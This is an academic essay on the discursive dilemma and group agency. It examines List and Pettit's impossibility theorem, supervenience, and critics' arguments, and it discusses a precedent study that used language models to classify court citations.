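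List and Pettit take this idea from Donald Saari, who made the same point about preferences, and they allow two reactions to it. One is that the conditions are reasonable and the result is a genuine paradox. The other is that nobody should expect consistent results from a rule that takes no account of whether the voters are consistent. The second reaction seems right for a group that wants to act on its judgments. Such a group needs its judgments to fit together, and separate totals don't record how each member's judgments fit together.

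Saari's point concerned Kenneth Arrow's older and more famous impossibility theorem of 1951, which is about ranking three or more options. Suppose one voter prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, another prefers *y* to *z* to *x*, and a third prefers *z* to *x* to *y*. Majorities then prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so the group's preferences run in a circle. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship can always avoid such failures while meeting a few modest conditions. A ranking can be restated as a set of judgments such as "*x* is better than *y*", and List and Pettit use this to derive a theorem about rankings that resembles Arrow's. Their theorem requires stronger forms of equal treatment, but it doesn't assume, as Arrow's does, that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. They see no obvious way to translate judgments into rankings, and neither theorem follows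 trivially from the other.

### What a group can give up

A group that needs consistent judgments must give up at least one of the conditions. Each choice has different drawbacks, and only some allow the group to reach a judgment that no member holds.

The group can do without universal domain if its members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this pattern unidimensional alignment. The members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. If their number is odd, majority voting on every proposition gives the group the same judgments as the person in the middle, because any majority fills more than half of the line from one end and so includes that person. The group's judgments are therefore as consistent as that person's.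 The judges in the tort case could not form such a line. On each question a different judge disagrees with the other two, so each of the three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

But nobody can guarantee alignment. Discussion may bring members closer together, though List and Pettit cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason to doubt this. In *Group agency* they expect disagreement to persist even on a panel of experts with no conflicts of interest. When members are aligned, the group never has an opinion its middle member lacks, so it is not the kind of case Quinton's critics need.

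Giving up completeness is easier to arrange. If a group accepts only what all its members accept, it will never contradict itself. A less strict threshold also works. Suppose a group of *n* members votes on *k* questions and accepts a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. Each proposition the group accepts is then rejected by fewer than *n*/*k* members. The group accepts at most *k* propositions, one for each question, so fewer than *k* × *n*/*k* = *n* members reject one or more of them. At least one member therefore accepts them all, so they must be consistent.

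For *p*, *q* and *p* ∧ *q* the threshold is two-thirds, and for ten questions it is nine-tenths. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 accept both *p* and *q*, 30 accept only *p*, and 30 accept only *q*. The group accepts *p* and *q* with 70 votes each, but it has no view on *p* ∧ *q*, because neither the 40 people who accept it nor the 60 who reject it reach two-thirds. The group could add *p* ∧ *q* because that follows from *p* and *q*, but then it would also give up systematicity, since it would accept a proposition with 40 supporters and leave out its negation, which has 60.

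List and Pettit think that a group that needs this much agreement will usually be in "a state of suspended animation". Here, too, at least one member shares everything the group accepts, including whatever the group infers from it, so the group could never adopt the pay sacrifice that all three workers reject. They are more dismissive of keeping completeness and tolerating contradictions, or of accepting premises while refusing to draw the conclusion, since such judgments could hardly guide anyone's action.

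The group can also treat its members unequally. In the simplest case, one person's judgments count as the group's. More realistically, a chief executive or a board settles any conflicts the votes produce, subject to appeal. List and Pettit think many companies work roughly like this, with a shareholder revolt as the last resort. This arrangement also departs from systematicity, because the executive's or board's decision on one proposition depends on which others the group has accepted.

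In fact, giving up anonymity alone leaves only dictatorship, as Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved. Call a set of members decisive if the group accepts a proposition whenever they, and nobody else, accept it. Under systematicity, the same sets are decisive for every proposition. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any set of members and let them accept *p* while everyone else accepts ¬*p*. The group has to accept exactly one of the two, so either that set is decisive or the remaining members are, but not both.
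2. Let *C* be the members who accept *p* and *D* those who accept *q*. The members who accept *p* ∧ *q* are the overlap of *C* and *D*. A consistent and complete group accepts *p* ∧ *q* exactly when it accepts both *p* and *q*, so the overlap is decisive exactly when *C* and *D* both are.
3. It follows that the overlap *K* of all the decisive sets is itself decisive. *K* cannot be empty. The empty set is its own overlap with the whole group, so if it were decisive the whole group would be decisive too, and step 1 rules that out.
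4. Pick anyone in *K*. A set that leaves her out is not decisive, because every decisive set contains *K*. By step 1, every set that includes her is decisive. The group therefore accepts whatever she accepts.

A weighted vote, in which senior members have two votes each, is therefore no way out, however fair the weights are.

The remaining option, which List and Pettit favour, is to treat propositions unequally. A group could start by giving up only neutrality. For *p*, *q* and *p* ∧ *q*, it could answer yes when all members say yes and no otherwise. Its answers would be consistent, because all members accept *p* ∧ *q* exactly when all accept *p* and all accept *q*. But a single member could force a no on any question, and the rule can give inconsistent answers if the agenda also includes "*p* if and only if *q*". Suppose some members accept only *p* and the rest accept only *q*. Everyone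 then rejects the added proposition, so the group answers no to all three. But if *p* and *q* are both false, "*p* if and only if *q*" is true.

Later theorems by Pauly and van Hees, Franz Dietrich and others show that this breakdown is typical, even when they require only independence instead of full systematicity. In a common version, if the propositions on the agenda are connected richly enough and the group must accept whatever all its members accept, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and independence. List and Pettit therefore conclude in *Group agency* that a group should give up both parts of systematicity.

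The premise-based procedure does this, since the group's answers on *p* and *q* determine its answer on *p* ∧ *q*, regardless of how many members accept *p* ∧ *q*. The premises must be logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. Otherwise the dilemma could return among the premises. With an odd number of members, or a rule for breaking ties, the procedure meets every condition except systematicity.

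One drawback is that the group may overrule a majority, or even all of its members, on the conclusion. Another is that the outcome depends on which propositions the group takes as premises. Pettit's party has to reject the extra spending in September if its earlier promises serve as the premises. If it had voted on the two kinds of spending first, the same members with the same opinions would have committed it to raising taxes. Whoever decides the order of the votes therefore has power over the outcome. List and Pettit accept that members may disagree about which propositions should come first, and that logic alone cannot settle the disagreement.

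A group can also depart from anonymity and systematicity together. In a divided-premise procedure, each member settles the premises assigned to it, and the group derives the conclusion from them. List and Pettit consider this inequality benign because it lets a group divide its labour. Suppose worker A decides whether the danger is serious, worker B whether the loss of pay is bearable, and worker C whether the device is effective. All three answer yes, so the company makes the sacrifice, though each of them rejects it. With a different assignment, the company might not make it. Among the ways out considered here, only those that settle some propositions by inference from others let a group reach a judgment every member rejects.

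### Letting members think again

List and Pettit treat the premise-based procedure as only a simple illustration of how a group can reach consistent judgments. Once someone has fixed the premises, the votes on them determine the conclusion, and the group cannot give up a premise it has accepted, even if the conclusion is unacceptable. A person who accepts two premises and then sees that they imply something absurd will often give up one of them.

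Straw votes give a group the same freedom. In the pay case, a straw vote would show that the company is about to accept three premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The workers can then either accept the sacrifice after all or vote to withdraw the company's judgment on one of the premises. If they withdraw the judgment that the danger is serious, the company ends up with exactly worker B's opinions. If they withdraw the one on effectiveness, it ends up with worker A's, and if they withdraw the one on the loss of pay, with worker C's. The company reaches a conclusion that none of the workers shares only if it keeps all three premises.

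The first round of votes no longer determines the result. Two groups could start with the same votes and make different repairs because one heard a better argument about the device or was more attached to its earlier decisions. If the discussion changes enough members' minds, the conflict disappears, as it does under alignment. But members can also vote for a repair without changing their minds, as a party member may agree to keep an old promise that she voted against.

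Straw votes take time and do not fully solve the aggregation problem. When members rank three or more repairs, their majority preferences could form a cycle, as in Arrow's example. In practice, someone will have to choose which repair the group considers first, or break a deadlock.

### Do real groups meet the conditions?

The theorem matters only if its four conditions are relevant to actual groups, and Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that they have very little relevance. They say the conditions do not generally describe how groups deliberate, and that only collective rationality is a reasonable standard for how groups ought to deliberate. They support this with interviews about the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules more than a hundred countries adopted. The interviews took place between December 2009 and September 2016, and fourteen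 of the 21 interviewees had worked for the board or its predecessor.

Against universal domain, Alexander and Morley point out that two people chose all fourteen members of the first board, largely for their similar outlook. The range of opinion narrowed further when the members split into two camps over "fair value" accounting and began calling each other "space cadets" and "dinosaurs". Alexander and Morley also see no reason for a procedure to handle absurd opinions, such as an accounting regulator's wish to abolish financial reporting. However, the proof needs only one pattern of disagreement about *p* and *q*, whichever members hold which view. Every view in that pattern is ordinary, so excluding absurd opinions does not rule it out. A board that splits into two solid blocs would avoid the problem, since the larger bloc would win every vote, but members who agree about fair value may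 still disagree about much else.

The board was also inconsistent. It withdrew a draft revision of one standard because the draft's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own conceptual framework, while another of its published standards kept a very similar definition. This shows that real groups sometimes violate collective rationality, but individuals are sometimes irrational too and are still agents. The withdrawal also suggests that the board regarded inconsistency as a fault. Alexander and Morley make a stronger point about completeness, that a group may be wise to put off a decision. List and Pettit can allow for some delay, since in *Group agency* they require only that a group make up its mind on the main issues it faces.

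The interviews describe a few forceful members who dominated the discussion. Some board members even wrote passages for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the proposals independently. This is still compatible with anonymity, which concerns how a procedure combines judgments, not how people came to hold them. A persuasive member who changes three colleagues' minds still has one vote. Alexander and Morley raise a stronger objection to anonymity when they say that a company should give its finance director's opinion extra weight on finance. But the theorem without anonymity shows that unequal weights, short of a dictatorship, do not remove the problem as long as the procedure must satisfy systematicity.

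Their case against systematicity is the most persuasive. People normally judge a proposition partly by how well it fits their other beliefs, and it would be odd to forbid a group to do the same. Groups also bargain. In 1995 the international body of stock exchange regulators gave the IASB's predecessor three years to produce a core set of standards, and would endorse none of its standards if it failed. The predecessor copied most of one standard from its American counterpart and voted it through with little debate about the content. The members' views on the content counted for less than their wish to keep the organisation alive.

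List and Pettit can agree with nearly all of this, because they too think that groups should abandon systematicity. They value the theorem mainly because it points to ways out of the impossibility of meeting all four conditions at once. They do not offer the conditions as a description of real groups, or as standards that a group should meet together. If the accounting board screened its members, deferred to experts and traded one standard for another, it was taking several of the theorem's ways out at once.

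Alexander and Morley nonetheless expose a real gap. The theorem shows that a group has to give something up, but not what any particular group has given up. A board that avoids contradiction by choosing like-minded members may never hold a judgment that its members lack. Even when a group abandons systematicity, as the accountants did under pressure from the regulators, an observer who knows each member's motives may be able to explain the decision completely. List and Pettit therefore cannot show that the group's judgments are irreducible to those of its members without a further argument about how the two depend on each other.

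## Supervenience without reducibility

List and Pettit base this further argument on supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the second determines the first, so that two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, the term became prominent in the twentieth century, when philosophers suggested that moral properties supervene on natural ones and mental characteristics on physical ones.

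The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same weight and colours as the original, because these properties supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. But only the copy is a forgery, so being a forgery does not supervene on that arrangement, because it also depends on who painted the canvas.

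If a group's attitudes supervene on its members and their organisation, two groups whose members are alike and organised in the same way must have the same beliefs and goals. This rules out a group spirit that could change its mind while the members and their organisation stayed the same. Supervenience leaves open which facts about the members matter to which of the group's judgments, and the case for irreducibility depends on this.

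### Two forms of supervenience

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) distinguish two forms the dependence could take. Under propositionwise supervenience, the members' judgments on each proposition fix the group's judgment on that same proposition. Under setwise supervenience, only the members' whole sets of judgments across connected propositions fix the group's judgments. They argue that the dependence must be setwise.

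To state the difference exactly, take two groups that use the same procedure. Let *J*ᵢ be the set of judgments that member *i* of the first group holds and *J*ᵢ′ the set that the corresponding member of the second group holds, and let *J* and *J*′ be the two groups' own judgments. Propositionwise supervenience requires that, for every proposition φ,

if each member *i* judges φ in the same way in both groups, then φ is in *J* if and only if it is in *J*′.

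Setwise supervenience requires only that

if *J*ᵢ = *J*ᵢ′ for every member *i*, then *J* = *J*′.

The propositionwise requirement is the same as the independence condition in the impossibility theorem. The setwise requirement is much weaker, and every aggregation function meets it by definition.

Two companies with three workers each show how one requirement can hold without another. Both use the premise-based procedure to decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. The workers in the first company vote as in Pettit's pay case, and those in the second reject every premise.

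| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **First company** | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Worker D | No | No | No | No |
| Worker E | No | No | No | No |
| Worker F | No | No | No | No |
| **Second company** | No | No | No | **No** |

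All six workers reject the sacrifice, but the first company accepts it and the second does not. Knowing only what the workers thought about the sacrifice, someone could not tell which company would accept it. The companies' judgments on the sacrifice therefore do not supervene propositionwise. Their judgments on the premises still do, since each company's view of the danger, for example, depends only on its workers' views of the danger.

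We can count how often the first company's procedure would produce such a conflict. Each worker can accept or reject each of three premises, which gives 2³ = 8 possible sets of judgments per worker and 8³ = 512 combinations for the three workers. A premise passes if at most one worker rejects it, which can happen in four ways, so the company accepts the sacrifice in 4³ = 64 combinations. In 22 of these, at least two workers accept all three premises and so agree with the company. In the other 42, the company accepts the sacrifice even though a majority of the workers reject it.

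The group overrules all three workers in only six combinations. Each worker must reject at least one premise, but at most one worker can reject each premise. So each worker must reject exactly one premise, different from the others', which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. These counts show that propositionwise supervenience fails in many cases less extreme than Pettit's, but they are not probabilities, because people in the same workplace will not form their opinions at random.

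### What else fixes a group's judgment

The members' judgments alone do not fix the group's judgment. Workers A, B and C would unanimously reject the sacrifice if they voted on it directly, so the group's judgment must also depend on the procedure. In Pettit's version of the thesis, copying a group's judgments requires copying both its members' judgments and their "individual dispositions to accept a certain procedure". On this view the procedure is still a fact about the members, because it exists only through their readiness to treat the result of the chairperson's count as final.

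A group's past also matters. Two political parties might have members who hold the same opinions in September, although only one party promised in March not to raise taxes. That party may have to vote down new spending that the other can approve. If its members remember the promise, the parties differ in what their members remember. But if everyone has forgotten it, and the secretary will find it in the minutes just before the vote, the parties differ until then only in their written records.

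The philosopher Brian Epstein, who criticises individualist accounts of society in *The Ant Trap* (2015), objects that facts about groups depend on much more than the people in them. Suppose that two boards in different countries, each with ten directors, vote 6–4 to sell a factory, and all the directors intend to follow company law, whatever it is. If one country's law requires a simple majority and the other's requires two-thirds, it seems that one company has decided to sell and the other has not, even though the two boards could be exactly alike.

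Some facts of this kind do not threaten List and Pettit's thesis, which is only about attitudes. A fire at night can make a company insolvent before any of its members hears of it, but insolvency is not an attitude. Functionalism can handle some of the remaining cases. Suppose nobody at the second company has heard of the two-thirds rule, and the managers put the factory on the market. The vote then guides what the company does, so it plays the role of a decision. The law makes the sale invalid without changing what the company is trying to do.

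But this answer does not cover every case. If the company's lawyers will check the statute and would stop the sale on reading it, the company's dispositions already depend on a text that none of them has read. The thesis therefore has to be wider than "the members and the way they work together". The facts that fix a group's attitudes must include the members' judgments and dispositions, the procedure, the group's records, and any outside rules the members defer to.

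Even this wider thesis leaves no room for a group spirit, since people write and apply the minutes and the laws. The example of the two companies also still holds. Even if both have the same laws, records and procedure, the workers' opinions of the sacrifice do not settle what their company thinks of it. But the wider thesis could become trivial, meaning only that a group's attitudes depend on whatever they depend on. To avoid this, its defenders need to list the relevant things without mentioning what the group believes.

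### Four meanings of "reducible"

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit claim that a group agent's attitudes are not "readily reducible" to those of individuals. The claim could mean at least four things, and the discursive dilemma does not support all of them.

A group's judgment on a proposition might be reducible in the sense that it follows from the members' judgments on that same proposition. The dilemma rules out this kind of reducibility for any group that behaves like the first company, and the impossibility theorem shows that the difficulty is not limited to the premise-based procedure. This kind of reducibility matters most for Quinton's view that a group believes something only if all or most of its members do.

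A group's judgment might instead follow from all the facts about its members and organisation together. The dilemma does not rule this out, and supervenience implies it once we include the records and outside rules. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes this point against List and Pettit. It accepts that a group agent must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition may depend on their attitudes to others. But it denies that this makes facts about the group hard to reduce, or impossible to predict from facts about the members.

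The pay case supports this objection. Anyone who knows the procedure and the nine votes on the premises can predict with certainty that the company will accept the sacrifice. A large organisation may be unpredictable in practice, but so is a stock market, which List and Pettit do not consider an agent. If irreducibility meant unpredictability, the dilemma would not establish irreducibility.

Reducibility can also be a matter of definition. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, asks whether we can always restate a claim about a group "distributively", as claims about its members. "The Simpsons went to church" is easy to restate, because it means that Homer went, Marge went, and so on. "Russell and Whitehead wrote the *Principia Mathematica*" is harder, because it does not mean that each of them wrote it, or that one of them did. Still, we could presumably explain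 it by describing what each man contributed.

The pay case also has a distributive definition. The company judges that the sacrifice is justified if and only if at least two workers support each of the three premises. This definition mentions only the workers, and it is exactly right for this company and this question. But a definition of what it is for *any* company to judge something would have to cover every possible procedure, including those not yet invented. The dilemma does not settle whether such a definition exists.

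Pettit has a separate argument that some talk about groups resists translation, which starts from the word "I". Suppose a man learns that someone called PP believes *p* and also believes that *p* entails *q*. He has no reason to revise his own beliefs until he realises that he is PP. Similarly, the members of a group may know that a certain group is committed to *p* and to "*p* entails *q*", but they will not conclude *q* on the group's behalf until they think of those commitments as *ours*. Pettit concludes that we cannot translate talk of "we" into talk of "I", or into impersonal descriptions of named people. He does not find this mysterious, because the impersonal facts still fix which sentences about "us" are true. His argument explains why members need the word "we", but an outside observer can say "the company accepts the sacrifice" without using that word, so the argument leaves open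 whether the observer could define the company's attitudes in terms of its members.

Finally, reducibility could mean that explanations in terms of individuals can replace explanations in terms of the group. Whether they can do so depends on how many different arrangements of individuals could have produced the same group attitude.

### Multiple realisation

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009), in *Non-reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, consider a similar problem about minds and brains. If a brain state is enough to make someone raise an arm, it may seem that the intention to raise it has no causal work left to do. List and Menzies reply that a cause has to make a difference to its effect. Roughly, *F* makes a difference to *G* if

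1. *G* occurs in relevantly similar situations where *F* occurs, and
2. *G* does not occur in relevantly similar situations where *F* does not occur.

An intention is multiply realised if many different brain states could each have been that intention. If the person would still have raised the arm with the same intention but slightly different neural firing, then the exact pattern of firing does not meet the second condition, because the action would have occurred without it. The intention may meet both conditions.

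The same test applies to the company that buys the safety device. The exact pattern of votes did not make the difference in this sense. If worker A had also accepted that the device was effective, the pattern would have been different but the company would still have bought it. The company's judgment that the sacrifice was justified passes the test, since without that judgment it would not have bought the device. Sixty-four patterns of votes could have realised the judgment, and the company would have bought the device under any of them.

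A reductionist can easily answer this in the case of three workers. The statement "each premise had at least two supporters" is about individuals, covers all 64 patterns and no others, and also passes the test. Multiple realisation also arises without the dilemma. If the company instead took a majority vote on the sacrifice itself, four patterns of votes would give a yes, and no single pattern would be the difference-maker.

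The argument is stronger for regularities that hold across many organisations. "Firms that judge a safety device to be worth its cost tend to buy it" may be true of a firm whose workers vote on premises, a firm whose owner decides alone, and a firm that divides the question among three departments. Probably no short description of individuals covers all three firms and excludes everything else. List and Kai Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, hold that we need group-level explanations when a social regularity is robust to changes in how individuals realise it. Whether a given regularity is robust in this way is an empirical question. Multiple realisation can therefore justify keeping some group-level explanations, but it does not show that we need one for every group with a discursive dilemma.

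### Does a group's intention have to follow a rule?

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that the dilemma supports the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit's. He calls a group intention rule-determined if it follows from the members' attitudes by a rule, such as majority voting. He reconstructs their main argument as follows:

1. The group intentions that people identify in ordinary and scientific talk are not all both rational and rule-determined, because the rules that people actually rely on do not guarantee rationality.
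2. All of these intentions are rational.
3. So not all of them are rule-determined.

Flanagan thinks the argument has a hidden premise, that people can identify a group intention that no rule determines. The conclusion follows without it. If some group intentions are either not rule-determined or not rational, and all of them are rational, then some are not rule-determined. But if the hidden premise is false, so that every intention people can identify is rule-determined, then (1) implies that some of these intentions are not rational, and List and Pettit have to give up (2). So Flanagan is really challenging the assumption that group intentions are always rational.

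Flanagan's case against the hidden premise concerns how we find out what somebody thinks. We usually learn a person's intentions from what that person tells us, without knowing anything about the neurons that produced them. A prime minister's spokesman can tell us what the prime minister intends because she has told him. A company has a spokesman too, but in Flanagan's view the company itself cannot tell him anything, so the only way to learn what it intends is to find out what its members think and apply the rule that turns their attitudes into the company's.

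Flanagan therefore proposes a more modest standard of rationality for groups, under which a group's intentions should not form a cycle, as majority preferences can, but need not fit the group's beliefs about the reasons for acting. He points to *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from other states in federal court. The five justices in favour relied on two conflicting grounds, neither of which had majority support. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but people still attribute the decision to the Court.

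The argument about testimony is open to doubt, because we attribute beliefs and goals to cats and chimpanzees, which give no testimony. Flanagan replies that behaviour without testimony may reveal anger, but not a decision to offer someone a particular contract. Yet a customer who receives a signed offer from a company normally knows what the company intends without knowing how any director voted. The signature counts only because some rule authorises the person who signed, as Flanagan could point out, but the customer need not know that rule, let alone the directors' opinions.

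A simpler answer is that the premise-based procedure is itself a rule. When the first company accepts the pay sacrifice, a rule determines its judgment, yet none of its workers shares that judgment. Flanagan objects that fixing the premises in advance gives a group consistency without real rationality, because the group never reflects on which of its judgments to give up. But he accepts that a straw vote allows such reflection, and he counts it as another kind of rule, whose result would presumably be rational. He doubts whether people refer to such rules when they say what a group intends.

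Flanagan's version of reductionism is therefore compatible with setwise supervenience, and with a group judgment that every member rejects. It is incompatible with List and Pettit's stronger claim that some group attitudes are "not a systematic function" of the members' attitudes. List and Pettit need only the weaker claim that a group's attitude to a proposition is not always determined by its members' attitudes to that proposition alone.

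### How later judges treat divided decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses data on Supreme Court precedents to test whether people treat a group as having a mind of its own. The study examines cases like *McDonald*, where a majority supported the holding but no majority supported either of the grounds for it.

According to the study, later judges who treat the Court as a single rational agent should assume that it had a reason for its holding, and give that reason as much authority as the holding itself. Judges who think that the Court holds only what most of its members hold should treat the holding as a stronger precedent than the reason. The Court's reason is most likely the ground given by the plurality, the largest set of justices who supported the outcome for the same reason. The study also covers the rival ground in a concurrence, an opinion by justices who supported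 the outcome for a different reason.

The researchers began with an existing list of 146 dilemmas from Supreme Court decisions between 1946 and 2010. They read each decision and found five in which a majority supported the holding but only a minority supported the grounds it rested on. They then used o3, a language model made by OpenAI, to search public databases of court opinions. The search returned 24 cases, of which 15 passed a manual check, including four of the original five, bringing the total to 16. The researchers left out two recent cases because the database did not yet include the later decisions that cited them.

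For the remaining 14, GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, classified each later reference to the holding or one of its grounds as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral references and calculated an average score for each proposition, which was higher the more the positive references outnumbered the negative ones. They then compared the scores within each case.

| | Cases where holding scored higher | Cases where it scored lower | Ties | Median difference (95% confidence interval) | One-sided *p*-value |
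|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding compared with plurality's ground | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.055) | about 0.04 |
| Holding compared with concurrence's ground | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.030 (0.007 to 0.141) | about 0.01 |

In *McDonald*, the holding scored 0.181 higher than the ground that only Justice Thomas accepted. The comparison with the plurality's ground matters more for the argument, and there the differences ranged from 0.124 in the holding's favour to 0.200 against it. The holding scored higher than both grounds in only seven of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether holdings tend to score higher than both grounds gave a *p*-value of 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold, or 0.212 when ties counted against the holding. The researchers conclude that the Court's dilemmas give no reason to believe in group minds.

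This is modest evidence that later judges give more weight to what a majority supported. With differences this small and only 14 cases, a few mistakes in GPT-5's classifications could change the result. The comparison is also confounded by the propositions' logical roles. The researchers write that the propositions in each case differ systematically only in their level of support, but one is a conclusion and the others are grounds for it. Judges can agree that a right binds the states while disagreeing about which clause makes it binding. They might therefore treat conclusions more favourably than grounds even if both had majority support.

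A more basic problem is that List and Pettit's account does not predict equal treatment for these cases. In *McDonald*, the justices voted on the outcome instead of deriving it from majority votes on the premises. A court that decides this way has not made its judgments consistent at the group level, so List and Pettit have no reason to say that it adopted the plurality's ground. The study is evidence against the idea that people automatically attribute a coherent set of reasons to a divided group, but it does not test a group that uses a premise-based procedure and acts on the result.

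### Weak and strong autonomy

Botting accepts that groups can be autonomous, but only weakly. A group is weakly autonomous if it has some property that no member has, but has it because of related properties of its members. It would be strongly autonomous if it had the property without any member having a related one. He takes the distinction from a debate about moral responsibility that the philosopher David Copp began.

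In one of Copp's examples, a gunman tells a prime minister to release a dangerous prisoner or be killed, and she releases him. She had an obligation not to, but her right to save her own life outweighed it, so we should not blame her. The government acted through her, and it has no life to save, so its obligation still stands. Copp concludes that the government, but not the prime minister, is responsible, all things considered. The example shows only weak autonomy, because the government's responsibility depends on an obligation that she had too.

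Copp also imagines a prison board that votes down a plan to improve security, after which a riot ends in bloodshed. Each member who voted against the plan had a good private reason, so Copp blames the board and excuses those members. Kirk Ludwig, a critic of group minds, asks about a case where the board has only one member, Ted, with the same excuse. He thinks it would be odd to blame the board and excuse Ted. Botting answers that Ted's excuse is personal to him and so does not excuse the board. This separates the board's guilt from Ted's, but people who don't already think a board can be guilty may share Ludwig's reaction.

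Copp argues for strong autonomy with a discursive dilemma. Each member of a university committee thinks a candidate for tenure excels in two of three required areas, but each sees a different area as the exception. The committee tells the candidate that a majority found him excellent in each area, and then votes unanimously against him. Copp thinks the university has treated the candidate unfairly and is to blame, even if nobody could have foreseen the problem and no individual is at fault. Botting disagrees. He argues that the committee members had some obligation to grant tenure, even if their duty to follow the procedure outweighed it, and he doubts that the university is to blame all things considered.

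Botting argues the same about beliefs. If a committee or company accepts a conclusion that all its members reject, it does so because they accept enough of the premises. On his view, the pay case therefore shows only weak autonomy. This seems right, and supervenience allows nothing stronger. A group whose judgments did not depend on any of its members' attitudes would be the kind of group spirit that List and Pettit reject.

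Pettit tries to show how much the company differs from its workers by looking at what the workers intend. When the chairperson announces that the company will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends that it should. The announcement then leads the workers to form intentions to play their parts. Ludwig's account suggests a reply. As *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes it, each member of a voting group already has a conditional intention to support whatever option wins. Each worker could similarly have intended from the start to go along with the sacrifice if all the premises passed. This explains how the company can act without a mysterious will of its own. But a worker can intend to go along with a decision without judging that it is right, and none of the workers judges that the sacrifice is justified.

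Botting goes further and claims that weak autonomy is not enough to make a group an agent in its own right. His argument assumes, as he acknowledges in a footnote, that if a property of a whole supervenes entirely on properties of its parts, we can restate any claim about that property as claims about the parts. Multiple realisation gives a reason to doubt this assumption, at least if the restatement has to be a definition that someone could write down.

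The assumption may also prove too much. If a person's beliefs supervene on the states of her neurons, it seems to imply that they reduce to those states. Botting replies that neurons have no beliefs, whereas the members of a group do, so beliefs first appear at the level of individual people. This reply excludes groups because of what they are made of. But functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, and the discursive dilemma cannot settle that disagreement.

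## Whether the group is really an agent

Even if a company accepts a conclusion that all its workers reject, a sceptic can deny that the company believes anything, and say that people have merely agreed to act on a line in the minutes. Realists, such as List and Pettit, think some groups really are agents. Eliminativists think we could drop all talk of group agents without loss. The discursive dilemma cannot settle this disagreement by itself, because both sides can accept the same account of how everyone voted and what happened next. List instead bases his case for realism on what social scientists have to assume to explain what organisations do.

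### The indispensability argument

List states his argument in three steps:

1. Ascribing agency to certain organised collectives is indispensable for explaining their behaviour.
2. If ascribing a property to something is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

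List supports (1) by pointing to economics and political science, where standard models treat firms, parties and states as agents. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's idea of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Suppose an airline cuts its fares whenever a rival starts flying one of its routes, and raises them again when the rival leaves. We can explain this by saying that the airline wants to keep its passengers and believes the rival will take them. This explanation would still work if the airline replaced all its pricing staff, and it lets us predict what the airline will do when a rival enters another route. Tollefsen (2002) argues in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations of this kind.

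List takes (2) from a wider principle in the philosophy of science, that our best theories are the best guide to what exists. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, so we are justified in thinking both are real. This justification is provisional, because a better theory might do without them or we might have some special reason to distrust the theory we have.

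The argument is therefore only as strong as the theories behind it. Roth thinks it is weaker than a similar argument from physics would be, because social scientists often explain the same events in terms of individuals who pursue their own ends. He also mentions a puppet that appears to act intelligently, though the puppeteer's mind is enough to explain what it does. In the same way, a charismatic leader's mind may be enough to explain what the leader's followers do. This makes (1) most plausible for organisations whose actions can't be explained by one person's mind. The company that accepts a pay sacrifice against the opinion of every worker seems to be one of them.

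### Dennett's test for agency

To apply the argument, we need a way to tell when something's behaviour calls for an explanation in terms of agency. List, Pettit and Tollefsen rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we take the "intentional stance". We assume that the thing is rational, then work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. We predict that it will do whatever would achieve what it wants if its beliefs were true. If this reliably gives us predictions that we could not easily get another way, the thing is an agent.

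*Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) describes the two stances that Dennett contrasts with the intentional stance. We take the design stance when we press the L key on a keyboard and expect an L to appear on the screen because the designers intended it to. But if someone has spilled water on the keyboard, we can predict that the key won't work only by considering its physical parts, which is the physical stance. Neither stance is much help against a chess computer. Nobody could work out its next move from its circuits in a reasonable time, so a sensible opponent assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win.

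In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen defends interpretationism, the view that something is an intentional agent if and only if we can interpret it as one. She writes in *Groups as Agents* that interpreting a group is "just an extension" of interpreting individuals. If assuming rationality works as well for a company as for a neighbour, we have no reason to call only the neighbour an agent. Tollefsen also requires an agent to have a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and for which others can hold it responsible. This would presumably exclude the thermostat, which List accepts as a trivial agent.

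An interpreter has to assume that an agent is rational in three ways: its attitudes fit one another, its actions fit its attitudes, and its beliefs generally fit the facts. The discursive dilemma concerns only the fit between attitudes. A company could have consistent beliefs and still be impossible to interpret if those beliefs had nothing to do with its surroundings.

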